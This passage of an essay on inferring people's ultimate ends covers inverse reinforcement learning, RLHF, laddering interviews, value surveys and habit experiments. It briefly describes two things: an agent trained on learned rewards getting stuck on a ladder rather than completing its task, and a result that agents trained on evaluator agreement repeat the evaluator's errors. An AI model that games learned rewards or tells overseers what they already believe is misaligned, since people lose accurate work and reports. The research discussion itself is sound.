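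The table also covers only three ends, and only cases in which Ruth has exactly one of them. Most people in her position would care about both their own health and their father's, so a better model would estimate how much weight she gives to each. An end that the observer never thought of is a worse problem. If Ruth got the shot because a cruise line required it, and stayed away because she had quarrelled with her father, the observer would still divide all the probability among the three listed ends and become more confident in a wrong one.

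### Does inverse reinforcement learning mistake value for reward?

De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning, as researchers usually practise it, cannot infer ends from means. An algorithm that observed Miriam getting vaccinated might infer that being vaccinated is itself rewarding. It would then have treated V, the total value of vaccination, as r, its terminal value. He adds that the algorithm could not infer that she wants to avoid the flu, because it would not represent how vaccination is connected to that goal.

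The standard method, however, starts with a model of what leads to what. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes the usual starting point as a *Markov decision process* without the reward function, which leaves a set of states, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. If having the flu is one of the states and the shot makes it less likely, the algorithm can explain Miriam's choice to get vaccinated by a negative reward for the flu. De Font-Reaulx partly concedes this when he says that reinforcement learning already has the basic tools, in methods that use a world model.

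His charge holds in some circumstances. If a clinic's records stop at the injection, the algorithm has to assign the reward to the injection because it has no later state to assign it to. The algorithm may also model how the world works, while Miriam acts on how she thinks it works. Even with complete records and a correct model, the algorithm may be unable to tell whether she gets vaccinated because she dislikes the flu or because she likes being vaccinated.

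### Two explanations of the same habit

For some purposes the choice between explanations doesn't matter. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an introductory essay on learning a utility function from behaviour, notes that much inverse reinforcement learning aims only to imitate people. A program that only has to book Miriam's usual shot can use either explanation, but it would need the right one to predict what she would want in new circumstances.

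A simplified chain has three states, unvaccinated, vaccinated and well. Miriam values the discomfort of the shot at −1 and staying well, which the shot guarantees, at 10. If she skips the shot, she falls ill and scores 0. The shot is worth −1 + 10, or 9, so she gets it.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one can change the rewards in such a problem without changing the best course of action. One chooses any function Φ that gives a number to each state, with 0 for final states, and adjusts the reward for moving from a state s to the next state s′:

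new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ still 1, the formula adds Φ of a state when Miriam enters it and subtracts the same amount when she leaves. The total for any complete path therefore changes only by −Φ of her starting state, which is the same whatever she does. Engineers use this method, called *potential shaping*, to speed up learning, since it lets them reward progress toward a goal as well as reaching it.

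Let Φ be 10 for "vaccinated" and 0 for the other states. The shot now scores −1 + 10 − 0, or 9, and going from vaccinated to well scores 10 + 0 − 10, or 0. According to the original rewards, Miriam dislikes the needle and wants to be well. According to the new ones, she loves being vaccinated and doesn't care about her health. Both sets of rewards predict that she will get the shot every winter, so watching her for more winters would not show which is right. Setting Φ at 4 for "vaccinated" would give a third explanation, with 3 for the shot and 6 for health, and other values would give infinitely many more.

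Now suppose this year's vaccine doesn't work against the virus going around, and Miriam knows it. If she wants to be well, the shot is worth −1 and she will skip it, but if she loves being vaccinated, it is still worth 9 and she will get it. Or suppose a new pill keeps people well without vaccinating them. If she wants to be well, the pill is worth 10 and she will choose it over the shot, but if she only wants to be vaccinated, the pill is worth nothing to her.

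This disagreement arises because the record is incomplete. In the old environment nobody went from vaccinated to ill, so an observer could write down "9 for the shot, 0 for everything afterwards". Those figures depend on the old vaccine having worked, which the record doesn't show. Shaping alone doesn't cause the disagreement, because the complete formula also covers the step from vaccinated to ill, which it scores at 0 + 0 − 10, or −10. The useless shot then totals 9 − 10, or −1, as it does with the original rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that potential shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment.

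*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) therefore proposed learning rewards that depend only on a person's state, so that they cannot encode what an action used to lead to. The method also requires the environment to work in a certain way. Restricting rewards to states would not be enough in Miriam's chain, because "9 for being vaccinated, 0 for being well" already depends only on states.

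Real people are less consistent than Miriam has been so far, and their lapses are informative. If she forgets her flu shot every few years but never forgets her mortgage payment, the mortgage probably matters more to her. Skalse and colleagues proved that even an unlimited record of someone who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake leaves two kinds of ambiguity, potential shaping and *redistribution*. Redistribution moves reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

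Redistribution produces the confusion that worries de Font-Reaulx. With the risks from the earlier example, a reward of −100 for the flu gives Miriam an expected −4 with the shot and −10 without it. An observer could instead assign −4 to every winter with the shot and −10 to every winter without it, whether or not she falls ill. Both assignments give the same expected rewards, so they predict the same behaviour, including how often she forgets. But the second makes vaccination worth 6 for its own sake and gives the flu no importance. If next year's vaccine leaves her with an 8% risk, a winter with the shot is worth −8 under the first assignment but still −4 under the second.

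Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Wherever the new environment works differently from the old one, almost any answer can be reached from some set of rewards that fits the old behaviour perfectly. The result depends on allowing the reward for an action to vary with what happens next. An observer who assumed that the flu is equally bad whenever it occurs would rule out the −4 and −10 assignment. That assumption is reasonable, but it comes from general knowledge of people, not from the record of what Miriam did.

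They also show that combining different kinds of evidence can reduce the ambiguity. They suggest collecting data from several environments, because most kinds of evidence have similar gaps when they all come from one. An observer would learn more about Miriam from one winter with a useless vaccine than from twenty ordinary ones. Because her beliefs connect the shot to the flu, the observer could learn as much from her reaction to news that the vaccine doesn't work, even if the news were false. The drawback is that an observer has to wait for or arrange events that separate a particular means from its end. For some wants, such events may never happen. For example, few people ever have to choose between keeping their freedom and being much happier without it.

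### Judging a clip by what comes next

Another way to get around the ambiguity is to have people compare short pieces of behaviour. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which developers use to train chatbots, a person sees two clips or two answers and picks the better one. An algorithm then looks for rewards that would explain the choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons would identify the reward of every possible step if people judged each clip only by the rewards in it and made mistakes in a particular regular way. Miriam could compare catching the flu after a shot with catching it without one, which would show that the shot itself matters little to her.

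People seem to judge clips by more than the rewards in them. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every step loses the agent 1 point. In one two-step clip the agent heads straight for its goal, and in the other it wastes its moves. Both clips score −2, so someone who looked only at the rewards would have no preference, but most people would pick the first. The same researchers had earlier found that a *regret* model fits human choices better. In this model, people judge each action by how much worse it is than the best one available, so the first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4.

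This comparison is called the *advantage* of an action. It is the total a person can expect after the action, minus the total they could expect by acting as well as possible. In the original chain, getting the shot has an advantage of 0 because it is the best action, and skipping it has an advantage of −9. If people choose by regret but the algorithm is designed for people who choose by reward, the values it learns as rewards are advantages.

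Knox and colleagues show that this mistake need not harm performance. Potential shaping produces advantages when Φ is set to the best total available from each state, so a program that maximizes them still acts as the person would want. They suggest that this is why the usual training method works well in practice even though it describes poorly how people choose. But the program has learned which actions were right in one environment. If the vaccine stops working, the −9 for skipping the shot is out of date, and the program can't correct it from the list of advantages, which contains nothing about the flu.

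The estimates also have to be accurate. The best action in each state should have an advantage of exactly 0, but small errors can shift the estimate away from 0. If the estimated advantages around a loop of actions add up to more than 0, a program that treats them as rewards can repeat the loop forever and never finish its task. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations in small grid worlds to compare this kind of program with one that took the action with the highest estimate. The two performed differently in 75 of the runs. In 73 of those, the researchers' hypothesis about such loops correctly predicted which program would do better.

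Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a more damaging confusion. They assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the rewards they expect to follow from where it ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that if an algorithm ignores those expected rewards and learns from comparisons between single steps, then with enough data the reward it learns for each state will equal the state's total value, apart from a constant. This result makes de Font-Reaulx's criticism precise, but for learning from comparisons rather than for standard inverse reinforcement learning.

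Unlike advantage, value isn't cancelled when the agent leaves a state or stays in it. An agent that receives the full value of a means each time it is there can do best by staying there. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with another chain of three states. An agent waits in a common state that gives a reward of 0, passes through a means that gives −1, reaches an end that gives a large reward, and then returns to the common state. Suppose the end gives 100 and the agent has only a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step. Going round this circuit earns an average of about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward for the means is 5 instead of −1, the agent can collect 5 per step by staying at the means, against about 1.03 for continuing round the circuit. It therefore stays there and earns −1 per step by the true measure, the worst possible result, even though the learned reward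 for the means is only a twentieth of the end's reward.

A version of this happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an agent trained on learned rewards stopped at the top rung and stayed there. The key ends the level and can be collected only once, but the agent can stand on the ladder indefinitely. They expect similar failures wherever the end is hard to revisit and the means is easy to repeat, though their theorem covers only the three-state chain.

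The same confusion would spoil predictions about people. In another of their examples, an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, it should cook them more often. If she only wants to be healthy, and may even dislike vegetables, it should look for healthier ice cream. An assistant that merged the two explanations into a high score for vegetables would not offer the healthier ice cream.

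*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to change how people choose. It tests training and interfaces that encourage people to choose according to the preference model the algorithm assumes, without changing what they want. An observer could in principle use this to separate terminal from instrumental values, by getting Alice to judge only the meal in front of her and ignore its effects on her health. This requires her cooperation, so it wouldn't help an observer who had only a record of her purchases.

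### Layered plans are not layered values

De Font-Reaulx reviewed Bayesian methods for inferring rewards and found none that included a hierarchy of values. Cundy and Filan's 2018 paper does use a hierarchy to infer what people want, but it is a hierarchy of plans. People simplify decisions by choosing among familiar routines, such as taking a taxi or walking, without considering every possible movement. Someone might take a taxi across town without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. Cundy and Filan didn't want an algorithm to conclude from this that the person "prefers sitting in taxis".

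They tested the idea on a simulated taxi driver in a grid of 25 squares. The driver lost 1 point for each move, except moves into certain squares, which might stand for quiet streets or ones the driver enjoyed. The algorithm had to work out which squares these were from five journeys, choosing among about 6.7 million possibilities. The driver also had routines, such as going to a familiar square near the destination and continuing from there. An algorithm that allowed for routines gave the correct answer a probability of 0.55, even though it wasn't given the ones the driver used, compared with less than 0.03 for an algorithm that ignored routines.

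They then used records of real people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking on links. The algorithm was given the first part of a player's route and had to choose between the player's target and a random article equally far away, so guessing would be right half the time. Adding routines for reaching popular articles, such as "United States" and "Europe", raised average accuracy from 62% to 66%. The best-fitting version had about 150 of these routines. It did about as well as an earlier method based on the similarity of the articles' texts, but not as well as the best existing method, which used hand-designed features.

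The model gives the taxi driver a layered plan but a flat set of rewards, so it doesn't represent him as wanting a quiet street for the sake of something else. Ruth may want the shot for her father's sake, and his health for the sake of more years together, yet still decide everything one step at a time. News also affects the two kinds of layers differently. If Ruth learns that the shot doesn't work, she no longer has a reason to get it. A driver who learns of a faster road may keep using the old one because he knows it well. An observer who assumed he chose his route for its results might wrongly conclude that he likes some street along it.

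So Cundy and Filan's work is best seen as an improvement to the likelihoods, the middle terms in Ruth's table. It describes more realistically what a person with given ends would do, which makes the inference from acts to ends more accurate. But the method was hard to scale, because the number of ways to divide a journey into routines grows exponentially.

### When the person may be wrong

The results on shaping and redistribution assume that the observer knows how the person thinks the world works. Without that assumption, the same act can be evidence for very different ends. Suppose the observer puts the chance that Ruth acts for her father's sake at 0.7, and then sees her visit him while she is coughing. In the table, that act has a probability of 0.1 if his health is her end and 0.8 otherwise. The chance that she acts for his sake therefore falls to 0.07 / 0.31, or about 0.23.

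But those figures assumed that she thinks her cough is catching. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she thinks it is an allergy, in which case she would visit 90% of the time if she cared about his health and 80% of the time otherwise. The observer now has four combinations to consider:

| Her end | What she thinks the cough is | Prior × likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her father's health | An infection | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.056 |
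| Her father's health | An allergy | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.126 |
| Something else | An infection | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.192 |
| Something else | An allergy | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.048 |

The first two products make up 0.182 of a total of 0.422, so the chance that she acts for her father's sake is about 0.43. If the observer then learns that she thinks it is an allergy, the chance rises to 0.72, slightly higher than before the visit. Knowing this belief turns her action from evidence against that motive into weak evidence for it.

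Researchers have tried to infer beliefs and ends together. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, mention a method from 2018 that attributes people's poor choices to misunderstandings of how the environment works, and one from 2020 that infers both a reward function and the person's beliefs about what leads to what. But adding beliefs makes the ambiguity worse. A man who keeps penicillin away from his sick sister may love her and think it is poison, or hate her and know that it is a cure. An observer cannot tell which from his behaviour alone, and needs separate evidence about his beliefs, such as what he has read or what his doctor told him.

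Dandekar and colleagues study people's beliefs about the machine being trained. In their example, a person compares a short route for a self-driving car along the edge of a cliff with a longer, safer one. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will choose the cliff route, while someone who thinks it makes mistakes will choose the longer one, even though both want the same thing. In an experiment, the researchers used simple prompts to change participants' beliefs about the agent's abilities, and the participants' preferences changed too. An algorithm that ignored those beliefs could infer that one group cared less about safety than the other.

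People may also be wrong about what a machine has already done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers an evaluator who sees only part of a machine's behaviour and judges what they think happened. It proposes modelling how the evaluator forms beliefs from observations, then using that model to infer from the feedback what the evaluator wants. Many such models can fit the same feedback, including a useless one that would require already knowing what the evaluator wants. Choosing a useful model therefore requires independent information about how the evaluator thinks.

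The observer's beliefs can also be wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner that can't see the full state of the world and estimates it with an imperfect model. Errors in those estimates carry over into the rewards it learns, adding to the usual error from having too few comparisons. More comparisons reduce the second error but would not by themselves correct a bad model. An observer who was wrong about how flu spreads could misjudge which of Ruth's acts protected her father, however many of them they saw.

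A result proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) suggests that training a machine directly on people's judgements would not avoid these difficulties. It concerns an agent that answers questions and scores a point when its answer matches the evaluator's. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, an agent that performs well enough in training will give the evaluator's mistaken answer, even when its own best guess is different. This would be fine for predicting what the evaluator will say, but it is a poor way to discover ends. If Ruth really got the shot for the bonus but sincerely believes that she did it for her father, an assistant that she grades on its explanations will learn to give her father as the reason.

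## What people answer when asked why they want something

An observer who can't tell from Ruth's behaviour why she got her flu shot could ask her. Market researchers have a standard method for this, called *laddering*. The interviewer finds something the person prefers, asks "Why is that important to you?", and repeats the question for each answer until the person has no further reasons. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Laddering* traces the method to a 1965 dissertation by Dennis Hinkle, who argued that the more abstract a person's ideas are, the more they resist change. If that holds for ends, an observer who learned a person's ends once could use them to predict the person's preferences for years.

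In 1982 Jonathan Gutman proposed a means-end theory of shopping, in which people choose a product for its attributes, want the attributes for their consequences, and want the consequences for the sake of personal values. Reynolds and Gutman (1988), in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*, explain how to interview people using this theory. In their first example, a woman in a study of salty snacks wanted flavoured chips for their strong taste. The strong taste made her eat less, eating less kept her from getting fat, and not getting fat gave her a better figure, which mattered to her self-esteem.

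An observer with only her receipts would probably conclude that she likes strong flavours. The ladder leads to other predictions, for example that she would welcome smaller bags and would go off flavoured chips if she found herself eating more of them. It also includes her belief that a strong taste makes her eat less, which is useful because behaviour alone often can't separate a person's beliefs from their ends. But a ladder has no numbers, so to compute the value of a new snack to her, an observer would still need to know how much less she expects to eat and how much she cares about her figure compared with her lunch.

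### Pressing for a further reason

Interviewers often begin by naming three products and asking how two of them are alike and different from the third. In one study of restaurants, this produced comparisons such as hamburgers versus chicken, which did not lead to deeper reasons. The interviewers then added an occasion, such as a mother who has been out shopping with her children and wants to stop for lunch on the way home. A ladder of reasons built around that lunch may not predict where the same woman eats with her colleagues.

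A typical interview takes 60 to 75 minutes. About three quarters of people produce two or three ladders, and the rest can't produce more than one. Ladders that start from different products may well lead to the same value.

Many people run out of reasons early, and Reynolds and Gutman recommend several ways of getting them to continue. One respondent always bought wine coolers, a mildly alcoholic drink, in 12-ounce bottles, and said it was a habit. When the interviewer asked why they didn't buy the 16-ounce bottle, the respondent said that it gets warm before they can finish it, so they throw the rest away, which wastes money, and they are responsible for the family budget. The purchase may really have become a habit, even though this explanation sounds convincing. If so, the respondent would keep buying small bottles even if the large ones cost the same.

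Another respondent liked the carbonation in wine coolers but saw no benefit in it and had "no particular reason" for liking it. When the interviewer stayed silent, the respondent said that the bubbles made the drink crisp and refreshing, then that it quenched their thirst after mowing the lawn, and finally that it was like a reward for finishing a chore they disliked. Reynolds and Gutman put "accomplishment" at the top of this ladder. The silence may have drawn out a real reason, or the respondent may have made up a plausible one to end it, and the transcript doesn't show which. "Accomplishment" is also the researchers' interpretation, since somebody who rewards themselves after mowing the lawn may just want some pleasure after an unpleasant hour.

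I think a third case counts against the method more seriously. A man said he drank a cooler after work because it was satisfying and, when pressed, that he just enjoyed it. For Hume, someone who gives this answer has named an ultimate end. The interviewer treated it as a block and asked what he would drink instead. He said that with beer he finds it hard to stop, then falls asleep early and misses the chance to talk to his wife. The finished ladder runs from the drink's taste to a good family life and leaves out his enjoyment. He may well care about both, but an observer using this ladder would predict that he would happily swap the cooler for any drink that kept him awake.

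One respondent said they drank wine coolers because the coolers were there. To get past this block, the interviewer asked why the respondent's friends served them at parties. The respondent guessed that the friends wanted to impress people, and the resulting ladder ends in self-esteem.

Reynolds and Gutman know that people give superficial answers to sensitive questions. They tell interviewers to stay neutral and not show approval or surprise. They also say an interviewer can reveal a personal fact, usually an invented one, to make the respondent less inhibited, but they consider this the most dangerous option. A neutral manner reduces the pressure to please, but "Why is that important to you?" still implies that a further reason exists.

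After two decades of use, it was still unclear how far to trust the answers. In *A hard look at hard laddering*, Phillips and Reynolds (2009) concluded that both "soft" laddering, the open conversation described here, and "hard" laddering, which uses a more rigid format such as a questionnaire, still needed validation. They also found that results are less ambiguous when a study meets the method's basic assumptions.

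### A map of nobody in particular

Researchers usually want to know about a market, so they sort people's answers into a few dozen codes and then combine the ladders. In Reynolds and Gutman's worked example, which uses hypothetical data from 67 people, "not too tired", "not too drunk", "don't say dumb things" and "don't get numb" all become "avoid negatives of alcohol". With separate codes, each answer would be too rare to show up in the results. But the differences matter for predicting one person's preferences. Someone afraid of falling asleep might want coffee at the party, which would do little for someone afraid of saying something stupid.

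The researchers then count how often one code leads to another. Four of the hypothetical people link carbonation directly to quenching thirst, and two more link them indirectly. With 50 to 60 respondents, analysts typically try several cutoffs, requiring a minimum of three to five mentions for a link to count. They draw the links that meet the cutoff in a *hierarchical value map*, with product attributes at the bottom and values at the top.

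A chain on the map need not match any respondent's ladder. If some people say that bubbles are refreshing, and others say that a refreshing drink feels like a reward, the map will connect bubbles to reward even if nobody made that connection. The map also omits unusual reasons, because they fall below the cutoff. It is therefore a reasonable guide to what a stranger might want from a wine cooler, but it leaves out most of what distinguishes one person from another. Those individual differences are where de Font-Reaulx most needs a method that improves on population statistics.

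### Lists and circles of values

Psychologists have more often given people a ready-made list of values. In 1973 the social psychologist Milton Rokeach published a survey with 18 "terminal" values, such as freedom, happiness, salvation and a comfortable life, and 18 "instrumental" values, such as honesty, politeness, courage and cleanliness. Respondents rank the values in each set by their importance as guiding principles in their lives.

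Rokeach's terms resemble the ones used here, but his instrumental values are all ways of behaving, such as being honest. He thought of them as means to the terminal values, but they exclude means such as a flu shot or a bus pass, and a person can value honesty for its own sake. The survey also doesn't record which terminal value, if any, a respondent's honesty serves. Freedom and happiness are both on the terminal list, so someone who wants freedom only because it makes people happy could give the same ranking as someone who would keep it at the cost of happiness. The psychologists Keith Gibbins and Iain Walker doubted that Rokeach had good grounds for choosing these 36 values, and suspected that respondents interpreted the same words differently.

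Shalom Schwartz replaced Rokeach's two lists with a single set of ten basic values. He defined them as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance, and guide a person's life. His groupings mix Rokeach's terminal and instrumental values. In the questionnaire Schwartz published in 1992, for example, national security, a terminal value for Rokeach, and being clean, an instrumental one, both measure the value of security.

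Schwartz arranged his values in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible motivations, and values further apart are more likely to conflict. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, compare this to a colour wheel, where the boundaries between colours are partly arbitrary. They divided the circle more finely into 19 values and tested the result on 6,059 people from 10 countries. They largely confirmed the predicted order, using a statistical technique that places items close together when people rate them similarly. Earlier maps of this kind also revealed some distinctions within a value. Schwartz had counted wealth, authority over others and preserving one's public image as power, but the first two lay near achievement and the third lay nearer to security.

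Wealth lies near achievement on the circle because people who care about one tend to care about the other, whether or not they want either for the sake of the other. Distance on the circle therefore doesn't show which values are means and which are ends, so an observer can't use it to predict what Miriam would stop wanting if one of her beliefs changed. The circle could still help with an earlier step, because asking Ruth a few questions about her values would give an observer better starting probabilities for her possible ends than guessing would.

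### When a means serves more than one end

Goal systems theory is about how means and ends are connected in a person's mind. *A theory of goal-systems* (Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues, 2002) applied ideas from the study of cognition to motivation. It proposes that goals and means form a network of associations that follow the same principles as other associations in memory. Several means can serve one goal, and one means can serve several goals. Mouthwash, for example, can both prevent cavities and whiten teeth.

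The more goals people connect with a means, the weaker each connection becomes, and the less effective they think the means is for any one goal. Researchers call this the *dilution effect*. *Counterfinality* (Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which participants listed things they could accomplish in a library. Those who also had to list two goals they couldn't accomplish there rated going to the library as more useful than those who didn't.

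An added reward complicates the calculation of total value if it changes what a person believes about the original benefit. Miriam's flu shot was worth +6 for its protection and −1 for the sore arm, so +5 in all. If her employer offers vaccinated staff a bonus that she values at 4, the total should rise to +9. The bonus doesn't change how well the vaccine works, but if it makes her think that the shot protects her less, so that she values the protection at 5 instead of 6, the total is only +8. The formula still works if the observer knows what she believes after the bonus is offered, but the observer can't assume that she still believes what she did before.

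Schroeder and Fishbach (2015), in *How to motivate yourself and others*, report that people still prefer means that serve several goals, but value them less when pursuing only one of those goals. Miriam may therefore want the flu shot more with the bonus than without it, yet choose some other protection if she only wants to avoid the flu that day.

Schumpe and colleagues looked for the opposite effect, that harm to one goal might make a means seem better at serving another. Among 96 people with tattoos, those who had found getting tattooed more painful also thought it had been more effective for whatever they had wanted from it, with a correlation of 0.42. There are other possible explanations for that result, such as people justifying the pain to themselves afterwards. In an experiment, 49 students read a label for a mouthwash that either burned or didn't. Those who read about the burning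 one saw it as more harmful, and the more harmful they thought it was, the more effective they expected it to be. Miriam's sore arm could work the same way. If it convinced her that the vaccine was strong and that it lowered her risk by seven points, the shot would be worth 7 − 1 = +6 to her, the same as a painless one.

The formula has less trouble when alternative means are added. *Diluting Identity*, a dissertation on why people identify with groups, treats groups as means to goals. It found in two studies that people identified less with a group when they could think of others that served the same goal. We would expect something like this from de Font-Reaulx's subtraction, because losing one group matters less when another could take its place.

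Laddering interviews may change some of the values they are supposed to measure. UCLA Anderson Review's *Free Shipping* describes six experiments by Franklin Shaddy and Ayelet Fishbach, who found that people invest less time and money in something when they regard it as a prerequisite for something else. An interviewer who keeps asking what a diet is for may therefore make the respondent care less about the diet. The experiments did not involve laddering, so this is only a possibility.

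### The objectives people leave out

Even an honest and reflective person may not think of everything that matters to them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how much people leave out. They asked business students to list their objectives for an important decision, then to tick every objective relevant to them on a master list of about 30. The students then matched their own lists to the objectives they had ticked. If a ticked objective had no match, the student had recognized it as relevant but had failed to list it.

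| Decision | People analysed | Objectives ticked | Listed unaided | Only recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The numbers of objectives are averages per person. In every study, people listed fewer than half of the objectives they later ticked. The internship students were facing the decision at the time and had a week to think about it, with a reminder halfway through.

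The objectives that students left out mattered to them. In the second study, students ranked their top ten objectives a week after the exercise, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of these students, 35% had not listed the objective they now ranked first. The internship students rated their objectives from 1 to 9, averaging 7.4 for those they had listed and 6.8 for those they had only recognized.

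Some of the gap may come from the master list, because people can tick a reasonable-sounding objective that has never affected their decisions. Bond and colleagues added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings, and it averaged only 2.9. This suggests the students were paying attention when they rated. But the item wasn't on the master list, so it doesn't show how readily they ticked things that didn't matter to them. On the other hand, the researchers accepted some very generous matches, such as matching "an enjoyable environment" with making good networking contacts, which made the students' own lists look more complete than they were.

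The results also don't mean that people forget half their *ends*. Bond and colleagues deliberately didn't separate ends from means, because the same objective can be an end for one person and a means for another. The internship list included both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers". If a student wrote down only the job offers, an observer could probably still predict that they would like a better resume. Forgetting "is enjoyable to do" would be a worse omission, because an observer couldn't infer it from the job offers.

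Keeney found a similar pattern at Seagate Software, where he interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each on what the company should achieve. He prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and let them correct his notes afterwards. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the average executive had named 14 (36%). The executives agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted, which is weaker evidence than if each had endorsed every item privately.

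When someone doesn't mention a value, that is only weak evidence that they don't hold it. If there is a 50% chance that Ruth cares about her independence, and people mention about half of what they care about, her not mentioning it lowers the chance only to 33%.

Better questions can help people name more of their objectives. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) argue that people omit objectives because they don't consider a broad enough range and don't think hard enough about each part of it. In three experiments, people listed more objectives, of the same quality, when they were given the names of categories or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. Showing them sample objectives helped less. Schwartz's values might be useful categories for an interview about a person's whole life.

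People leave things out when they aren't prompted, but with many prompts they may agree to things that don't matter to them or invent reasons like the one about the lawn. Without an independent way to check the answers, an interviewer can reduce one error only by risking more of the other.

### Letting software ask

Software could make such interviews much cheaper. The undated help page *The background for this approach* describes a laddering program that stops after two levels. Its designers chose this limit because questions about values can quickly reach core beliefs that people aren't comfortable discussing, and they reasoned that a human interviewer can notice the discomfort in a live session but software can't. The same limit would have ended the snack eater's interview before it reached her figure or her self-esteem.

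Language models can also look for values in existing text. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, built a system in which one model picks out value-laden statements, another names the values behind them, and a third judges how strongly a subject holds each value. In an earlier test of the model that names the values, three human annotators unanimously approved 91% of its answers. Ye and colleagues used the system on text written by 33 language models under 21 prompts, and sorted the values into five groups, including social responsibility and risk-taking.

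Their subjects were machines, but one could run the first steps on Ruth's emails. The result would be a list of candidate ends, including some she might not think of in an interview. The list would not form a ladder, because Ye and colleagues, like Schwartz, group values that tend to vary together across subjects, which can't show which value a subject holds for the sake of another. If Ruth worries about her father's health in an email, his health might be one of her ends, or a means to another, such as keeping her promise to her mother. Software would have to ask her which it is, with the same risk of using too few prompts or too many.

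### Combining answers with acts

An observer can treat an answer as evidence, just as they would an act. Ruth's two acts left a 71% chance that her father's health was her end and a 7% chance that it was the bonus. Suppose she now says that she did it for him. Perhaps 90% of people with that end would say so, but so would perhaps 30% of people with other ends, because it sounds good. The chance that his health is her end rises to 0.639 / 0.726, or about 88%.

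If she says instead that she did it for the money, her answer is much more informative, because few people would claim this falsely. If 40% of those who want the bonus would admit it and only 2% of the others would say it, the chance that the bonus is her end rises from 7% to 60%. How informative an answer is therefore depends on how tempting it would be to give it even if it were false. An observer who took all answers at face value would overestimate how many people act for their fathers.

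Questions about beliefs may be more useful than questions about motives. Ruth's actions didn't show how she thinks flu gets into the care home. That belief could decide whether she favours the ban on visits, so asking her this one question could reverse the prediction. She has little reason to disguise her opinion, and she can give it without any insight into her own motives.

Asking people can also be faster than waiting to see what they do. An observer who wants to know whether Miriam values the shot itself or her health can ask whether she would still get it in a winter when the vaccine didn't work. She could answer years before such a winter came, but her answer would be a prediction of her own behaviour, and only what she did that winter could show whether it was right.

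## Means that become ends, and ends that change

The layered account predicts that Miriam will stop wanting a flu shot once she learns that it doesn't work. More generally, when a person stops believing that a means serves any of their ends, its total value should fall to whatever it is worth for its own sake. An observer may wait years for a flu vaccine to fail, but psychologists can create an equivalent situation in a laboratory.

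### Removing the point of an action

The standard method is *outcome devaluation*, which Adams and Dickinson developed for rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. They then put the rat back with the lever but deliver no food. Because no pellets arrive, the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, so it will press less only if it connects pressing with pellets and no longer finds them appealing. For comparison, other rats go through the same procedure with a food that played no part in the training, as *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*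 explains.

After moderate training, rats press less for the devalued food, as the layered account predicts, but after extensive training they keep pressing. Researchers call this a habit, meaning that the surroundings trigger the action whether or not the rat still wants the food.

The rats may keep pressing even if they no longer want the pellets and have not come to enjoy pressing. *Stimulus control of habits* reports that rats that had learned to associate sucrose pellets with nausea ate far fewer of them, but still pressed about as much as the comparison rats while no pellets came. Once pellets came again, they pressed less than the comparison rats. Their earlier pressing was poor evidence of what they wanted. Similarly, if Miriam goes to the clinic every October without thinking about it, an observer who sees her get a useless shot might wrongly conclude that she values the shot itself.

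Researchers have found it hard to produce such habits in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 participants to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one snack until they were full. Participants with three days of practice kept pressing for that snack, while those with one day of practice cut back. De Wit and colleagues tried to show a similar effect of practice in five experiments and failed each time. In one of these experiments, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to prevent electric shocks to their wrists, some with 6 practice trials and others with 99. The researchers then disconnected one wrist and told the students so. Students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist.

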